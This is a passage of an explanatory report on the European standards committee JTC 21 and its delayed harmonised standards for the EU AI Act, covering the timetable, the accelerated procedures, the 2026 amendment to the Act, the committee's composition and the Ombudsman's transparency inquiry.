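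In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) describe the resulting dilemma for CEN and CENELEC. A standard on bias that is too vague gives developers no useful guidance, but one that is too prescriptive cannot fit the variety of AI systems and social values. Davis and Schmidt also doubt that experts with such different interests can reach a consensus on bias.

Gornet talked to the experts and found that they disagree about this. She joined AFNOR's AI work in January 2023 and attended meetings of the JTC 21 group on foundational and societal questions. Between April and October 2024, she and the sociologist Hélène Herman interviewed 16 of the committee's experts for thirty minutes to three hours each. Six had a background in computer science, five in the standards process, and five in fields such as law and philosophy or in representing interest groups. Gornet and Herman first published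 the study in *A peek into European standards making for AI* (2024).

One interviewee said people in information technology believe ethics cannot be standardised because it is not tangible. This interviewee expected only a fairly general framework. Another remembered colleagues objecting that ethical standards were "too normative", but thought those colleagues had misunderstood the proposal. A third said the aim was to create conditions in which people could make ethical decisions, without making those decisions for them. A consumer representative said that only democratically adopted laws should set the content of fundamental rights, but that standards could describe the conditions under which a use of AI respects those rights.

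Many were also unused to writing standards that support a law. One said they did not know "how far we are allowed to hold the pen". Gornet concluded that standards bodies were avoiding hard choices by keeping their texts general, and that the trustworthiness framework might largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. The sixteen interviewees, whom Gornet chose for their variety, cannot represent the whole committee. The interviews are good evidence that the experts were divided and uncertain, but weaker evidence about the standards themselves, which were still unfinished.

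Gornet and Maxwell think standards can address rights by specifying how to carry out a risk assessment, who in a company is responsible for it, and how to calculate and publish several measures of fairness. In their view, a standard should leave regulators and judges to decide which measure matters most in a particular case, how much unfairness is tolerable, and how much accuracy to give up for fairness. For the recruitment tool, a standard could require the developer to report selection rates and errors for men and women in a common format. A court could then use the figures to decide whether the tool discriminates.

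The Commission's answer was to bring in more expertise. In a letter of 8 January, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including fundamental rights in a product safety law might seem a new challenge, but said that several organisations with relevant knowledge, including Equinet and the children's rights group 5Rights, were actively taking part, far more than for other product safety laws. Their participation helps with the lack of expertise, but it does not give a private committee a democratic mandate.

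EN 18286 is close to what Gornet and Maxwell recommend. It makes fundamental rights part of a provider's procedures, and the 2025 draft included an annex on consulting affected people. The annex was informative, meaning it offered guidance but imposed no requirements. The standard's subject, quality management, is also easier to standardise than bias because it is mostly about procedures.

A practical weakness of leaving value judgements to the law is that regulators and courts often become involved only after a system is in use. Providers of many high-risk systems assess their own conformity, so the company selling the recruitment tool will decide whether its results are fair enough until someone challenges it.

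## The timetable, the delays and the criticism, 2022 to 2026

A provider that assesses its own system needs finished standards to assess it against. Between October 2022 and February 2024, Bezombes changed the date he gave for them from 2024 to 2026.

### Three dates in sixteen months

In October 2022 Bezombes showed a timeline for developing the horizontal harmonised standards that included the date 31 October 2024. Much of it was provisional. He put question marks next to several steps, and he was working from a draft of the Commission's standardisation request because he expected the official version by the end of the year. The Commission issued the official request in May 2023. At the ENISA conference that month, his slides gave 30 April 2025 instead, six months later. There is no record of him explaining the change, but the late request is an obvious possible reason.

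Hallensleben, Hilding and Bezombes gave a third date when they presented the JTC 21 work programme on 5 February 2024. They listed three homegrown standards for publication in 2026: the trustworthiness framework, risk management, and data governance. Publication in 2026 would be at least eight months later than the date Bezombes had given in May 2023.

On another slide they asked how to build solid standards in two years instead of three to five. Two years from the Commission's request would have ended in May 2025. Publication in 2026 meant roughly three years, the lower end of the normal range. They also listed the people JTC 21 needed, including "People who can write!" and "People who can build consensus!!"

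In April 2025, Kroet reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that the standards had been due in August 2025, but CEN-CENELEC now expected the work to run into 2026. An official at the Dutch data protection authority had warned in December 2024 that time was running out.

### Why the standards were late

The April and August 2025 deadlines passed before any of the requested standards reached public enquiry. The quality management draft was the first to reach it, at the end of October.

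Adam Leon Smith, in an undated Substack post, blames the delays on the number and complexity of the standards, the standards bodies' limited resources, and the difficulty of reaching consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. The Commission was also asking for standards on subjects with no established state of the art. Smith points out that late standards are common in EU law, and that the revision of one cement standard had taken more than a decade.

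At JTC 21's November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen, Commission representatives linked the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The Commission later told the European Ombudsman that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and the way they fitted together.

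The state of the drafts supports both explanations. The group working on risk management was dealing with more than 400 "reconsideration requests" in December 2025, which suggests its members were struggling to agree. The group working on datasets had no working draft yet and was asking for more contributions, which suggests it had too few people.

### The October 2025 measures

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC responded at a meeting from 14 to 16 October 2025 by adopting measures meant to deliver the standards by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group, made up of experts already active in the work, to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these texts "for information and final comments".

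The boards also shortened the route to publication by letting CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote on a draft if its public enquiry has a positive outcome. JTC 21 then deals with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

This saves time but disadvantages people outside the drafting group. Suppose a trade union notices during the enquiry that a draft on risk management overlooks a danger to warehouse workers. Normally the committee considers the comment and can correct the text before the vote, but the shortened procedure lets it publish the standard with the gap and correct it later. If the Commission accepts that version, companies can rely on it until it is corrected. Choosing only experts who are already active also makes it harder for the small group to correct any imbalance in the committee.

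CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary. It said the working groups would still see each draft, the enquiry would stay open to everyone, and it had consulted the organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. These are real safeguards, but commenting in an open enquiry is less useful if the committee can postpone its answer.

The Commission supported the measures and, according to ETUC, said it would assess every requested standard before the public enquiry. This adds a step but should catch some faults before the shortened procedure begins.

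### The 2026 amending law

The delay also changed the AI Act. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules for high-risk systems should apply only once standards and other support were available. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, for example in hiring or law enforcement. This is 16 months later than the original date.
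- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. This is a year later than the original date.

The dates appear in the preamble to the *Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil modifiant les règlements (UE) 2024/1689* (2026), the French text before signature. The legislators say there that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment made compliance more burdensome than expected.

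Accounts of when the EU adopted the law differ because it went through several stages. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026. The official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

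Fixed dates make planning easier, but the rules will now apply whether or not the standards are ready. Makers of radio equipment have already faced this problem. According to Smith, nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive assessment by an outside body until the EU harmonised a standard for certain cybersecurity duties in 2025.

Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself as a fallback. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning any at that stage but could issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment. If a standard is merely late, companies are left without a clear substitute, because guidance does not bring a presumption of conformity.

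The amending law also lets all small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, meet the quality management duty in a simplified way. The Act had previously allowed this only for the smallest companies.

### EN 18286 and the unfinished drafts

CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 in summer 2026 and called it "the first harmonized European standard" for the Act. Legally, this was premature, because the standard gave no presumption of conformity until 14 October.

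EN 18286 did not need the shortened procedure because its formal vote closed in June. It was adopted three years and two months after the Commission's first request, within the usual three to five years.

The remaining drafts were at very different stages in December 2025, according to ETUC:

| Subject | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Public enquiry planned for 23 January 2026 |
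| Accuracy and robustness | Public enquiry planned for 11 February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | New draft expected that month, with an enquiry by February 2026 |
| Risk management | Draft due in mid-December |
| Cybersecurity | Under comprehensive redrafting after the Commission found it inadequate |
| Datasets | Working draft expected by early 2026 |
| Bias | Working draft expected by early 2026 |

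A separate international standard on logging was already out for consultation. None of the subjects in the table had a finished standard by late October 2026. The text on bias was still being drafted, so it is very unlikely to meet the fourth-quarter target.

EN 18286 took about eight and a half months to go from the start of its public enquiry to adoption, and another three to gain legal effect. If the remaining standards take roughly as long, their drafts must enter public enquiry by mid-December 2026 for companies to be able to rely on them when the first high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

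The standardisation request expires sooner, on 28 February 2027. To be ready by then at the same pace, a draft had to enter its enquiry by about mid-June 2026. Skipping the formal vote would give the later drafts more time. The Commission could also set a new deadline, as it did in 2025.

### Who sits on the committee

Critics complained about JTC 21's speed and about who was writing the standards. Bezombes had raised the second issue himself. On the last slide of his October 2022 talk, he listed "Making sure that the relevant EU stakeholders are contributing" as a challenge and named consumer associations, trade unions, associations of small firms, and accreditation and certification bodies.

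JTC 21 created a task group on inclusiveness three months later. ETUC and Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, initiated it, so the timing is not evidence that Bezombes's call had any influence. The task group later moved into the Strategic Advisory Group, the working group he was leading in February 2024.

The best-known criticism came in January 2025 from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying. Its researchers could not obtain a list of members, so they searched online, especially on LinkedIn, for people who said they took part in JTC 21. They found 143, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*:

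- 54 represented companies (38%)
- 24 represented consultancies (17%)
- 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%)
- 13 came from civil society (9%)

The other 29 belonged to none of these groups. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms and nearly a quarter from American ones. The Americans firms' representatives included four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM. Euronews (2025) reported at least three from Google, but two of them had recently left the company.

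The count covered fewer than three quarters of the registered experts, whose number the Commission put at more than 200. Experts who advertise their committee work online may also differ from those who don't. But the researchers' main finding was not controversial at the time. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority, which it considered normal for highly technical standards.

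A year later the Commission described the mix of experts differently, citing a survey that the inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025. In that survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal CEN-CENELEC platform, so outsiders can't easily check them.

Part of the disagreement may come from how each side classifies consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with companies, and together they made up 55% of its sample. If consultants were counted as independents, the company share would fall to 38%. Neither label is clearly right, because consultants do not have to declare publicly whom they are paid to represent.

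Headcounts also don't show how companies exert influence. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national bodies and send experts through each. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen experts from different countries defend comments by colleagues at the same company. These are recollections from a few people, but they describe a real weakness in a consensus system, where a working group can mistake one company's view for broad agreement.

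Hallensleben, the committee's chair, told the researchers that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, and that many participants prefer best-practice standards to enforceable requirements. Bezombes's 2022 call and the joint presentation of February 2024 both came before the researchers' criticism.

The EU funds some of the underrepresented groups. According to the European Commission, its average annual grants for all standards work, including AI, are €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer organisation ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. Small Business Standards also leads the working group that produced EN 18286. The Commission accepts that these organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

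### Secrecy and the Ombudsman's inquiry

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership of JTC 21 or the minutes of its meetings. Their rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, and their code of conduct limits what experts can reveal about who else attended. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and one working group's minutes, and the Commission answered that it did not hold them. Commission officials can see a member list, which shows the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

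Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. The inquiry concerned the Commission's supervision of CEN and CENELEC, because the two bodies themselves are private. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public should be able to see who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and ensure a better balance of interests.

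The European Commission replied in February 2026. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once its reference is in the Official Journal, so the public has no comparable right to see drafts and minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It pointed to other controls: seven of its officials were registered as observers, anyone could comment in the public enquiry, and Parliament or a member state could object to a standard after publication.

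The legal argument is coherent, but it means outsiders can examine the choices only after the experts have made most of them. The public enquiry is the outsiders' main chance to change the text, and the October 2025 measures allow JTC 21 to postpone dealing with their comments.

The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to have no conflict of interest. That requirement would exclude the AI companies whose technical knowledge the committee needs. This is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but a weaker reason to let consultants keep their clients secret, since disclosure would not exclude anyone. The Commission's only comment on disclosing who sits in the groups was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

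In the same reply, CEN-CENELEC said it had done more to inform the public than was usual for other standards. It cited JTC 21's website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. These help people follow the work, but they do not show who proposed a particular clause.

The written reply did not satisfy Anjinho, who asked in a letter of 30 April 2026 for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026). On 25 November, Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase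 civil society's participation.

Anjinho nevertheless made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press for more open procedures. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the outcome two days later. Parliament and the Council could go further by writing stricter duties into the planned replacement for the 2012 standardisation regulation.
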